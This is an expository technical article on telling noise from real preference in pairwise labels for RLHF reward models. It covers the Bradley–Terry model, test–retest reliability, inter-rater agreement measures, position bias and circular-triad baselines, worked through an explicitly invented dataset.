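# Separating noise from real preference in pairwise labels for reward models

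## What a preference label records and what counts as noise

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater, human or model, chose. Developers of language models collect many of these labels because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. They use the labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then use the scores to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers also ask finished AI systems pairwise questions to find out what those systems appear to prefer. In both uses, raters contradict themselves and one another, and anyone who works with the labels has to decide how much of the contradiction is error.

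### Collecting the labels

In the simplest interface, the rater reads two responses side by side and clicks on the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes finer scales. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the rater is forced to choose one response. Most developers then keep only the direction of the answer, so "much better" and "barely better" become the same label in the training data. The label is also purely relative, so the chosen response may still be wrong, only less wrong than the other.

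Many datasets hold more than two responses per prompt. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, raters ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. Many pairs from the same prompt share a response. The InstructGPT team found that the reward model overfitted when they scattered these pairs through the dataset, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt in one training batch.

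### Fitting a reward model

The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose a reward model scores A at 2.3 and B at 1.2. The gap is 1.1, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1.1)), or about 75%. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102.3 and 101.2 would also give 75%, because only the difference enters the formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise data can identify only these differences.

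Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If A scores 1.1 higher than B, a label for A adds 0.29 to the loss and a label for B adds 1.39. If this pair had 100 labels and 75 favoured A, the loss would be smallest at a gap of ln 3, or 1.10. The 25 labels for B would be useful because without them the fitted gap would grow without limit.

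Real datasets rarely have 100 labels for a pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, observe that each response typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to infer the gap from labels on other, similar texts. If a pair's only label is a contrary one, it is impossible to tell from that label alone whether it is the expected one in four or a mistake. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models tend to memorise such mistakes and that subsequent reinforcement learning amplifies them.

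In Sun, Shen and Ton's main derivation of the formula, each response has one true score, and each rater adds a personal bias to it and then chooses consistently. The randomness comes only from which rater receives the pair. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, the result is Bradley–Terry; a normal distribution gives the psychologist Louis Thurstone's older model. Bradley–Terry can also follow if each rater's choice varies randomly from one judgment to the next. With one label per pair, we therefore can't tell whether a 75% preference for A means that three in four raters always pick A or that every rater picks A three times in four.

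### Five sources of inconsistency

A slip is a label that contradicts the rater's own stable preference. For example, a prompt asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and one response gives 1989 while the other gives 1998. A rater who knows the answer but clicks on the wrong box has made a slip. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) suggests fatigue, misunderstanding and lack of attention as causes, and simulates such failures by replacing a share of the labels with random draws. With two possible labels, a random draw is right half the time, so replacing 20% of the labels makes only about 10% of all labels wrong.

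A guess between two equally good replies is different, because the rater has no preference for it to contradict. A rater who must choose between "Hi there! How can I help?" and "Hello! What can I do for you?" as replies to "Hello" may pick one this week and the other next week. Most pairs lie somewhere between this one and the Berlin Wall pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, assume that the chance of a correct label rises steadily from 50% as the true difference in quality between the replies grows.

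One model judge, JEV, fits that assumption closely. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), it compared 27,367 pairs of statements in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 37% of pairs where JEV gave its chosen statement a probability below 0.50, 1.4% of pairs where the probability was between 0.70 and 0.85, and none of the 12,103 pairs where it was above 0.95. The least certain fifth of the pairs produced more than four-fifths of the changes. Human raters may fit the assumption less closely, since a tired person can click the wrong box on an easy pair too.

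Some of those changes come from a position habit, a tendency to pick the option in a particular place regardless of its content. A hurried rater comparing two competent summaries of the same news article, for example, might take the one on the left. If a developer always puts the new model's summary there, the habit looks like a steady preference for the new model, and more data will not remove it. Shuffling the order makes the habit favour each model equally often. *JEV versus LLMs* found a pull of 0.11 on the probability scale towards the second position for the least certain pairs, and almost none for the most certain.

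Raters can disagree consistently even when none of them is careless. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One response tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the other begins with sympathy. One rater may always prefer the blunt response and another the warm one. They may differ in what they value, or they may have read the instructions differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to a second and actionable to a third. That kind of misunderstanding calls for better instructions, but asking the same raters again would not reveal it, because each applies their own reading consistently. Pairwise labels alone are also not enough to sort the raters into types afterwards, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof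 that this requires rankings of three or more responses.

The fifth source is a preference that is really cyclic. A rater's preferences among three explanations of a diagnosis can form a cycle if the explanations differ in accuracy, brevity and warmth, and the rater prefers whichever of two explanations is better on more of these counts.

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
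| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

Suppose a rater compares responses on accuracy, brevity and warmth, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. Response A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and warmth, and C beats A on brevity and warmth. The rater applies the same rule each time and would give the same three answers tomorrow. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, describes this mechanism, in which different aspects decide different comparisons. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

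If labels prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the three items form a circular triad, which *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) calls "the minimal unit of intransitivity". A single mistaken or guessed label can produce a circular triad, so finding one does not establish a cyclic preference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a pipeline for cleaning preference data, attributes cycles to near ties, subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and disagreement between groups of raters.

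### Noise for which purpose

Whether these sources count as noise depends on what the labels are for. Two common purposes already give different answers.

| Source | Training one reward model for the average user | Finding out what one rater or AI system prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Noise | Noise |
| Guess between equals | Noise in one label; in bulk, evidence of a gap near zero | Noise |
| Position habit | Noise if the order is random, bias if it is fixed | A fact about the rater, but not a preference between the responses |
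| Stable disagreement | Variation around the average | Signal |
| Cyclic preference | Noise, since no score can express it | Signal |

The most contentious question is whether disagreement between raters counts as noise. A company that wants a single reward model may be content to average over its raters, but averaging would discard the differences that someone studying users wants to measure. Liu and colleagues treat variation between users in PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models, as a scientific signal.

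Bias does more damage than noise of the same size because averaging doesn't remove errors that lean one way. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply this concern to the rater's state of mind. They argue that if stressful working conditions push many judgments in the same direction for weeks, a larger dataset will reproduce the bias. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not yet shown that it happens.

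### Weak preference or no preference

If a rater picks A over B 75% of the time, the split can be interpreted in two ways. In the random-utility interpretation, the value a person places on each response varies from one occasion to the next, and the rate of choosing A measures how far A is ahead on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% rate corresponds to a gap of 1.1 in log-odds. The occasional choice of B is therefore part of the signal. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this interpretation when a rater weighs legitimate considerations differently on different days, and they think training on such labels is defensible.

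The other reading comes from survey research. Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) examined how Americans answered the same political questions in repeated interviews. Many people's answers shifted as if at random. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, which is hard to explain if people were gradually changing their minds. Some of the data better fitted a cruder account, in which one group held fixed opinions and everyone else picked an answer afresh each time. Political scientists call the second group's answers non-attitudes because they express no preference, not even a weak one.

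Ghafouri and colleagues think the same thing happens in RLHF. In PRISM, one rater scored an identical exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The team collected 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. These proportions describe only cases already found to be inconsistent, and the raters scored single responses rather than choosing between two. The classification also depends on judging the content. An unstable score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting offers so little to have a preference about.

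A random utility model can treat a non-attitude as a utility gap of zero, for which Bradley–Terry already predicts a coin flip. This seems right for one pair with many labels. But when each pair has only one label and an analyst pools them, different preferences can produce the same overall rate. A rater who picks the longer response in 75% of pairs may lean three to one towards length on every pair, or may firmly prefer the longer response in half the pairs and guess in the rest (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). The utility gap is moderate on every pair in the first case, but large on some pairs and zero on others in the second.

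Labeling each pair twice would distinguish a rater who leans three to one on every pair from a rater who has firm preferences on half the pairs and guesses on the other half. If the two labels are independent, the first rater gives opposite answers on 37.5% of pairs (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). The second does so on half of the guessed pairs, which is 25% of all pairs.

### Baselines and an invented dataset

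That comparison of 37.5% with 25% uses two baselines. A baseline is the amount of inconsistency or agreement expected under a stated assumption, for comparison with the observed amount. Two raters who both flip coins agree on about half of all pairs, so 55% agreement is only five points above chance, even though it is a majority.

The rate of circular triads should also be compared with a baseline, because very different raters could produce the same rate. Two useful baselines are the rate expected from coin flips and the rate expected from a rater who has one true ranking but makes random errors at a realistic rate. Suppose 12% of triads are circular. If coin flips would also produce 12%, the labels give no sign of any preference. If the single-ranking rater would produce 12%, random error could explain the circular triads without cyclic preferences. If that rater would produce only 2%,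 something else would have to account for the rest.

A count of zero circular triads is not evidence of careful rating when raters rank the responses and software derives the pairs from the ranking, as with InstructGPT, because a ranking cannot produce a circular triad. Some fields routinely compute a baseline, the number of circular triads to expect from random choices. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where to place the labels of points on maps, used software that reports this baseline to measure each participant's consistency.

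An invented dataset has 500 prompts with four responses each. One rater per prompt labels all six pairs separately, in random order and with forced choice, which makes 3,000 labels. Raters reverse themselves on 18% of the pairs they see again, and a second rater disagrees with the first on 26% of pairs. Each prompt's four responses form four sets of three, or triads, so there are 2,000 triads in total, of which 290 are circular.

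## Repeating comparisons to measure reliability

The simplest way to find out how much of a rater's inconsistency is error is to show them the same comparison twice, which is called a test–retest design. If they pick response A on Monday and response B on Thursday, at least one of the labels does not record a stable preference. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) places this design among three kinds of reliability distinguished by the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff. Stability is a rater's agreement with their own earlier answers, reproducibility is agreement with other raters, and accuracy is agreement with a known standard. Preference labels rarely come with a known standard, so developers can usually measure only stability and reproducibility.

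### Setting up the repeats

The first step is to put some old pairs back into each rater's queue without marking them as repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a later session. They would draw the repeats at random, because a sample of hard-looking pairs would overstate how often raters reverse their choices across the whole dataset. In their example budget, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 labels, which cost another $250.

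The delay between judgments matters because raters who remember their earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use stored personal information, ten participants returned after three days and judged the same responses again without seeing their earlier choices. Longer delays have drawbacks too. Amidei warns that raters may be more tired or careless the second time, which would lower agreement for reasons unrelated to the pairs. He proposes looking for contradictions among sets of three comparisons instead, so that raters don't need to see any pair twice.

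Some repeats should swap the left and right responses. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to score the similarity of two chatbot responses from 1 to 5. Each person saw three of their pairs again, at least 12 items later, with the responses in reverse order. Of the 24 repeats, 16 received the same score for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. No score changed by more than one point. However, every repeat was reversed, so the changes could reflect either the order of the responses or ordinary instability in the ratings.

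The next check is a pair of identical responses. Qiu and colleagues showed each rater two such pairs per round, and 46 of the 48 similarity scores were the maximum of 5, while the other two were 4s. A low score would be a clear sign of inattention, because identical texts should score 5. A forced choice between identical responses has no correct answer, so it measures whether a rater habitually favors the left or right position. Over 40 such pairs, a rater without this habit would pick the left response about 20 times, and 30 left picks would be unlikely by chance.

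Finally, some pairs should go to more than one rater. Ghafouri and colleagues' example budget sends each item to a single rater, so its 500 repeats would measure stability but not agreement between raters. Qiu and colleagues sent each of their main pairs to three people. It helps to draw the shared pairs and the repeated pairs from the same random sample, because otherwise a difference between the agreement rate and the stability rate might only mean that one set of pairs was harder.

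### How many repeats are enough

In the memory study, participants preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 repeats, or 68%. The usual approximate 95% interval for a share p measured on n repeats is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here that gives 0.68 ± 0.11, or roughly 57% to 79%. The low end is not far above the 50% that coin flips would produce on a forced choice.

Even this range is too narrow, because the formula treats the 75 repeats as independent and they came from only ten people. If some people are steadier than others, the seventh repeat from one person adds less information than a first repeat from someone new. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction for clustered data, the Kish design effect, to describe raters who work under shared conditions:

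design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

In this formula, n is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. The same correction applies when each cluster is one person's repeats. With 7.5 repeats per person and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.65, so the 75 repeats are worth about 45 independent ones and the interval widens to 54%–82%. Recruiting more participants would narrow the interval faster than asking the same ten for more repeats.

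Suppose the invented dataset's 18% reversal rate comes from 300 repeats spread over many raters. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 14% to 22%, and halving its width would take 1,200 repeats.

Judging individual raters is harder. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15–20 repeats per rater, but even with 20, the interval around a reversal rate of 18% extends about 17 percentage points either side. Flagging anyone with seven or more reversals in 20 would still catch 94% of raters who answer at random, but it would also wrongly flag about 5% of raters whose true reversal rate is 18%. If only 20 raters in 1,000 answer at random, the rule would flag about 19 of them and 53 ordinary raters. A flag is therefore a reason to collect more repeats from a rater before discarding their labels.

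### Errors or guesses

A reversal rate of 18% has two simple explanations, and they describe very different datasets.

Suppose first that the rater has a stable preference on every pair, and that each label contradicts it with the same probability e. The rater reverses when exactly one of the two labels is wrong. This can happen in two ways, each with probability e(1 − e), so

d = 2e(1 − e)

An error rate of 10% gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. To get from the reversal rate to the error rate, solve for e:

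e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2 = (1 − √0.64) / 2 = 0.10

The reversal rate is a little less than twice the error rate because a rater who mislabels a pair both times gives the same label twice. This happens on 1% of repeated pairs.

Now suppose that the rater never makes a mistake but has no preference on a share g of the pairs, and flips a mental coin on those. Two coin flips differ half the time, so

d = g/2

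A reversal rate of 18% now means that the rater guesses on 36% of pairs.

If annotators are equally likely to err on every pair, about 300 of the 3,000 labels in the invented dataset are wrong. If they instead guess on some pairs, 1,920 labels are right and the other 1,080 have no right answer. Taking the majority of three labels per pair would cut a 10% error rate to 2.8% in the first case. In the second, it would only replace one arbitrary answer with another on the guessed pairs, so dropping those pairs or recording them as ties would be better.

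Collecting more repeats narrows the interval around 18% but doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict 18%. So does a mixture in which the rater guesses on 20% of pairs and makes errors on 5.3% of the rest. A third label on each pair doesn't help either, because both explanations predict three matching labels on 73% of pairs (0.9³ + 0.1³ for equal error and 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.25 for guessing). A fourth label would begin to separate them, since two-against-two splits should occur on 4.9% of pairs with equal error and 13.5% with guessing. But this calculation assumes independent answers, and a rater who sees the same pair four times is likely to remember it.

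The strength of a rater's stated preference is also evidence of reliability, and it takes less work to collect than a repeated comparison. If errors were equally likely on every pair, strong and slight preferences would be equally stable. In the memory study, participants stayed on the same side in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first called one response "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". We would expect a difference in this direction if people guess when two responses are nearly equal. But the 15-point difference has an interval of about −7 to 37, so the evidence is weak. The researchers still used only the "much better" judgments to test their reward model, which left 291 pairs.

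The study's scale also had a midpoint, "about the same". A participant who moved from "slightly better" to the midpoint counted as disagreeing with their earlier answer, although they had not reversed it. Slight preferences are only one step from the midpoint, which may explain part of the difference. Because moves to or from the midpoint counted as mismatches, the 32% of repeats that did not match is an upper limit on the reversal rate. If every mismatch had been a reversal, the formulas would give an error rate of 20% or a guessing share of 64%.

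### Using swapped repeats to find a position habit

Both explanations so far assume that guesses are fair coin flips, but a rater might instead always pick the left response when indifferent. If such a pair is repeated in the same order, this rater picks the same response again and appears perfectly consistent. If the order is swapped, the other response is now on the left, so the rater's choice reverses every time.

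More generally, suppose an indifferent rater picks the left response with probability q. The reversal rate on guessed pairs is 2q(1 − q) when the pair is repeated in the same order and q² + (1 − q)² when the order is swapped. These rates add up to 1, so their average is one half whatever q is. The following rates are for a rater who guesses on 36% of pairs and has firm preferences on the rest.

| How the rater guesses | Reversals, same order | Reversals, swapped order | Average |
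|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Left four times in five | 11.5% | 24.5% | 18% |
| Always left | 0% | 36% | 18% |

A developer who used only same-order repeats would conclude that the always-left rater was flawless. One who used only swapped repeats would apply g = 2d to the 36% disagreement rate and conclude that this rater guesses on 72% of pairs. With equal numbers of each, applying the formula to the average of the two rates gives the correct guessing share whatever the rater's habit, and the difference between the rates measures that habit. In the invented dataset, if the software draws a new left–right order each time it shows a pair, about half of the repeats are swapped, so the 18% is already such an average.

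Studies should also report the two rates separately. If raters remember some of their earlier answers, both rates will fall, but a large gap between them would still suggest position habit.

### Comparing one rater with another

In the invented dataset, two raters agree on 74% of pairs. Coin-flippers would agree on half, so only part of this agreement is informative. Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that the level expected by chance becomes 0 and perfect agreement becomes 1:

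κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each answer. If both choose the left response half the time, they agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of pairs, and the formula for kappa simplifies to κ = 2 × agreement − 1. Two raters who agree on 74% of pairs then have a kappa of 0.48, and a rater who agrees with their own earlier labels on 82% of pairs has a kappa of 0.64.

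Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from all the raters' pooled labels would differ. For two raters with balanced answers and thousands of labels, alpha is 1 − 0.26/0.50 = 0.48, almost the same as kappa. Alpha can also handle more than two raters and missing labels, and on a rating scale it can treat a gap of four points as worse than a gap of one.

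The choice of categories can change both chance agreement and kappa without changing any labels. Suppose the pairs compare a new model with an old one, and each rater prefers the new model 80% of the time. If the analyst codes the labels as "new" and "old" instead of "left" and "right", chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Raw agreement stays at 74%, but kappa falls to 0.19. The raters are just as reliable as before, but their shared tendency to prefer the new model now counts as chance agreement. It is therefore worth publishing the raw agreement and the coding alongside any kappa.

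Published consistency rates for preference data are modest. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found about 70% consistency between human annotators and domain experts, and about 64% between a group of AI annotators and the experts. The AI result reflects the models of that time and is now mainly of historical interest.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students relabel 720 pairs from an early RLHF dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. Two students labeled each pair, and they could answer "no preference." The two gave the same answer on 59% of pairs and chose opposite responses on 19%. The rule κ = 2 × agreement − 1 does not apply because there were three possible answers. A weighted kappa, which treats "no preference" as halfway between the two responses, was 0.40.

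Kappa rose to 0.64 when Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the pairs with the largest disagreements. They take this as a sign that the remaining data are of high quality, but removing disagreements will raise agreement in any dataset, even one with random labels. A fairer test would remove pairs based on two raters' answers and then measure agreement between two new raters on the remaining pairs.

### Separating error from stable disagreement

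Raters in the invented dataset reverse their own labels on 18% of pairs but disagree with each other on 26%. The extra eight points suggest that two raters have opposite stable preferences on some pairs. Let h be the share of such pairs, and suppose that both raters have the 10% error rate.

On pairs where their stable preferences match, their labels differ if exactly one of them makes an error, which happens 18% of the time. On pairs where their stable preferences are opposite, the labels differ unless exactly one of them makes an error, which is 82% of the time. The overall rate of disagreement is therefore

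0.26 = 0.18(1 − h) + 0.82h = 0.18 + h(1 − 0.36)

This gives h = 0.08/0.64 = 12.5%. Stable disagreement affects more than 8% of pairs because a rater who makes an error on a disputed pair ends up agreeing with the other rater, which hides the disagreement.

The guessing explanation also gives 12.5%, but as a share of the pairs on which the raters have preferences. If both raters guess on the same 36% of pairs, their guesses differ half the time, which produces 18 points of disagreement. The other eight points must come from the remaining 64% of pairs, and eight is 12.5% of 64. The raters' preferences therefore differ on 8% of all pairs.

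Guessing can explain the reversals only if some pairs are hard for both raters. If the raters guessed on unrelated sets of pairs, at least one of them would be guessing on 1 − 0.64² = 59% of pairs. They would disagree on half of these, or about 30% of all pairs, which is more than 26% even before counting any real difference of opinion.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's study gives some reason to doubt that a pair's difficulty is fixed in this way. Their students judged the same material twice, once by choosing between responses and once by scoring each response alone. The pairs they disagreed on in one format were mostly not the ones they disagreed on in the other, with a correlation of only 0.2. Students' own answers also matched across the two formats on just 60% of pairs, about the same as the agreement between different students. This isn't a true repeat because the format changed, but it suggests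 that a pair's difficulty depends heavily on how the question is asked.

The estimate of h is also imprecise. With 300 repeats and 300 shared pairs, the eight-point difference has an interval from about 1 to 15 points, which puts h between 2% and 23%. The estimate also assumes that both raters have the same error rate. If the second rater's were 20% rather than 10%, the two would disagree on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of pairs even with no stable disagreement. Repeats from the second rater would reveal this, because that rater would reverse on 32% of them. If enough raters label overlapping sets of pairs, Dawid–Skene estimation can fit a separate error rate for each rater.

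Qiu and colleagues' similarity scores look like stable disagreement. All 24 repeated scores for meaning were within one point of the original, whereas two different raters were within one point of each other in only 81.5% of comparisons. Raters reproduced their own exact scores more often for meaning than for any other kind of similarity, yet alpha between raters was lowest for meaning, at 0.33. They seem to have had different but settled ideas of when two texts mean the same thing. Three repeats from each of eight people are too few to measure this reliably.

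### What PRISM and PluriHarms show

Few public datasets include deliberate repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person happened to rate similar items in PRISM and in PluriHarms, which contains scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful a prompt is. Because both datasets collect ratings, they had to decide how large a change counts as inconsistent, and they chose 15 points. Scores of 90 and 70 for the same response would count as inconsistent, even though a rater who liked it that much might prefer it to a rival both times.

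In PRISM, 136 of 683 closely matched pairs of ratings (20%) differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of the 136 involved the same response, and only 44 the same prompt, response and model, so the 20% is not a failure rate on identical items. The researchers' figure of 57% non-attitudes applies only to the 44 fully identical cases. Estimating how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole would also require counting the identical items that people scored consistently.

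The PluriHarms analysis tests whether rewording a prompt changes its score. It uses three pairs of prompts that one of the researchers judged to make the same request in different words. Across these pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. For one pair, which asked about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave the two versions very different scores, but the mean scores were almost identical at 48 and 49. The changes went in both directions and largely cancelled, as random error would.

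For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the mean scores were 80 and 65, and 24% of raters scored the two requests very differently. These differences don't look like random noise, because raters tended to rate the version that mentioned "ignoring alarms" as more harmful. They may have been swayed by the wording, or they may have reasonably thought that this version was worse.

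Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency by dividing the variance of each rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance of randomly chosen scores from the same rater, without using repeated ratings. A careful rater who thinks that some privacy prompts are harmless and others are dangerous would have a high variance within the theme and could therefore count as inconsistent, so the changed verdicts may not all reflect noise.

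The raters with below-median inconsistency scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Keeping only these raters therefore makes the group stricter and perhaps more reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that inconsistent ratings are biased towards leniency. It could equally mean that the filter removes people with more lenient views, in which case the 18.6% would reflect whose opinions are counted. It would help to count how many verdicts change after removing a random half of the raters, and to test a filter based on true repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

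### When raters drift

The formulas for error and guessing assume that a rater's underlying preferences do not change between the two viewings. That assumption would fail if, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise but have not yet tested, stressful work gradually makes raters favour immediate comfort and validation. In their illustration, 20% of labels come from raters in this changed state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a given response. This moves the overall preference by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, from 50% to 53%.

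Repeating a comparison 20 items later would miss such a drift, since the rater is in a similar state both times and gives the same answer. Repeats several weeks apart could reveal it through the direction of the reversals. If 300 repeats produce 54 reversals between a warm response and a blunt one, random error should produce about 27 in each direction. If 40 went from blunt to warm and only 14 from warm to blunt, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

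That would still not show that stress was the cause. A change in the instructions or raters learning what the developer wants could produce the same pattern. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether preferences shift during a session, whether several raters shift at the same time, and whether the shift remains after allowing for the prompt's topic, the model version and revisions to the guidelines. If the shift disappears after those adjustments, their hypothesis becomes less plausible.

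### When disagreement isn't noise

Repeated comparisons can show that two raters consistently disagree, but not why. *Diverging Preferences*, a study of human-labelled preference datasets, sorts the causes of disagreement into ten categories under four headings: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. Only the last concerns mistakes. If a user asks for "something for my mother's birthday" and one response is a poem while the other is a toast, two careful raters can choose differently because the user didn't specify what they wanted. Raters can also agree about every fact in two answers but differ on whether a long, formatted answer is better than a short one.

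Calling the full 26% disagreement in the invented dataset "noise" is misleading. Eighteen percentage points are consistent with raters' own errors or guesses, and the other eight come from lasting differences between raters, if the raters are equally careful. A developer who attributes all 26 points to carelessness may replace good raters when the real problem is a vague prompt. Better instructions might remove some of the eight points, but not those caused by differences in taste.

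Standard reward models discard this distinction. *Diverging Preferences* found that models trained with the Bradley–Terry method could not distinguish unanimous preferences from divided ones, and tended to favour one response heavily even when raters disagreed. A developer who wants to preserve the distinction needs to collect labels from several raters on at least some pairs and record each label rather than only the majority's choice.

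## How many contradictions random answers produce

Repeating comparisons requires extra labels, but if raters have already compared three or more responses to the same prompt, a developer can also check the existing labels for circular triads, in which a rater preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Even a rater who flipped a coin for every pair would often seem consistent, so the first step is to calculate how many circular triads random answers would produce.

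### The eight outcomes for three responses

Three responses form three pairs, and a forced choice on each pair gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of answers.

| A or B? | B or C? | A or C? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | Ranking A, B, C |
| A | B | C | Circular |
| A | C | A | Ranking A, C, B |
| A | C | C | Ranking C, A, B |
| B | B | A | Ranking B, A, C |
| B | B | C | Ranking B, C, A |
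| B | C | A | Circular |
| B | C | C | Ranking C, B, A |

If a labeler compares three responses in pairs and picks each winner by coin flip, the eight possible sets of answers are equally likely. Two of them are circular (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, or the reverse), so random answers produce a circular triad 25% of the time and a consistent ranking the other 75%.

### Counting circular triads in larger sets

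The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith worked out the general case in 1940. Their method needs only the number of comparisons that each item won. In any set of three items without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 sets of three, one for each pair of items it beat. Adding these up over all the items gives the number of triads without a cycle, and the rest must be circular:

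T = C(n,3) − Σ s(s − 1)/2

Here n is the number of items and C(n,3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 is the number of triads they form.

R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, a manual page for statistical software, reproduces a 1940 example in which a dog chose between six foods, two at a time. Meat and chocolate each won four comparisons; biscuit, pear and cheese each won two; and apple won one. Counting the pairs of foods that each food beat gives 6 + 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 15 triads that were not circular. Six foods form 20 triads, so the other five were circular.

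Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency compares this count with the largest one possible:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max, where T_max = n(n² − 1)/24 for odd n and n(n² − 4)/24 for even n

Six foods allow at most 8 circular triads, so the dog's five give ζ = 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. Coin flips would also produce five on average, because each of the 20 triads has a one-in-four chance of being circular. They would produce five or fewer about 51% of the time, so the count is no evidence that the dog preferred any food to another, even though the code on the manual page labels this ζ "moderate consistency".

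A single answer can also change the count a lot. Four of the dog's five circular triads include its choice of apple over meat. If it had chosen meat, only one circular triad would remain and ζ would be 0.875. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, remarked that Kendall and Babington Smith had given only simplicity and convenience as reasons for counting triads. Another measure is the smallest number of answers that would have to change to produce a ranking, which is two for the dog.

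### What coin flips score

The expected number of circular triads from coin flips and its variance are

mean = C(n,3)/4, variance = 3C(n,3)/16

The mean follows from the eight outcomes. The variances of the triads add because any two triads are uncorrelated, even if they share a pair. If A beat B, only one of the four possible results of the other two comparisons in the triad A, B, C completes a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is still 25%. Each triad therefore contributes ¼ × ¾ = 3/16 to the total variance.

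Eight items form 56 triads. Random answers make 14 of them circular on average, with a standard deviation of √10.5 ≈ 3.2. The maximum is 20, so random answers score an average of ζ = 1 − 14/20 = 0.30. A score of 0.30 is therefore not evidence of even weak consistency.

The average score for coin flips is 3/(n + 1) for odd n and 3/(n + 2) for even n, so it falls as the set grows.

| Items | Triads | Expected circular | Standard deviation | Maximum | Average ζ | Chance of no circular triads |
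|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.50 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 5 | 0.50 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 20 | 5 | 1.9 | 8 | 0.375 | 2.2% |
| 8 | 56 | 14 | 3.2 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.015% |
| 30 | 4,060 | 1,015 | 27.6 | 1,120 | 0.09 | practically zero |

A ζ of 0.5 is therefore what chance gives on average with four items, but it is strong evidence against coin flips with 30. Sets of different sizes are easier to compare if ζ is rescaled, as kappa rescales agreement, so that coin flips score 0 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. The rescaled score is 1 minus the ratio of the observed count to the expected count. The dog scores 1 − 5/5 = 0.

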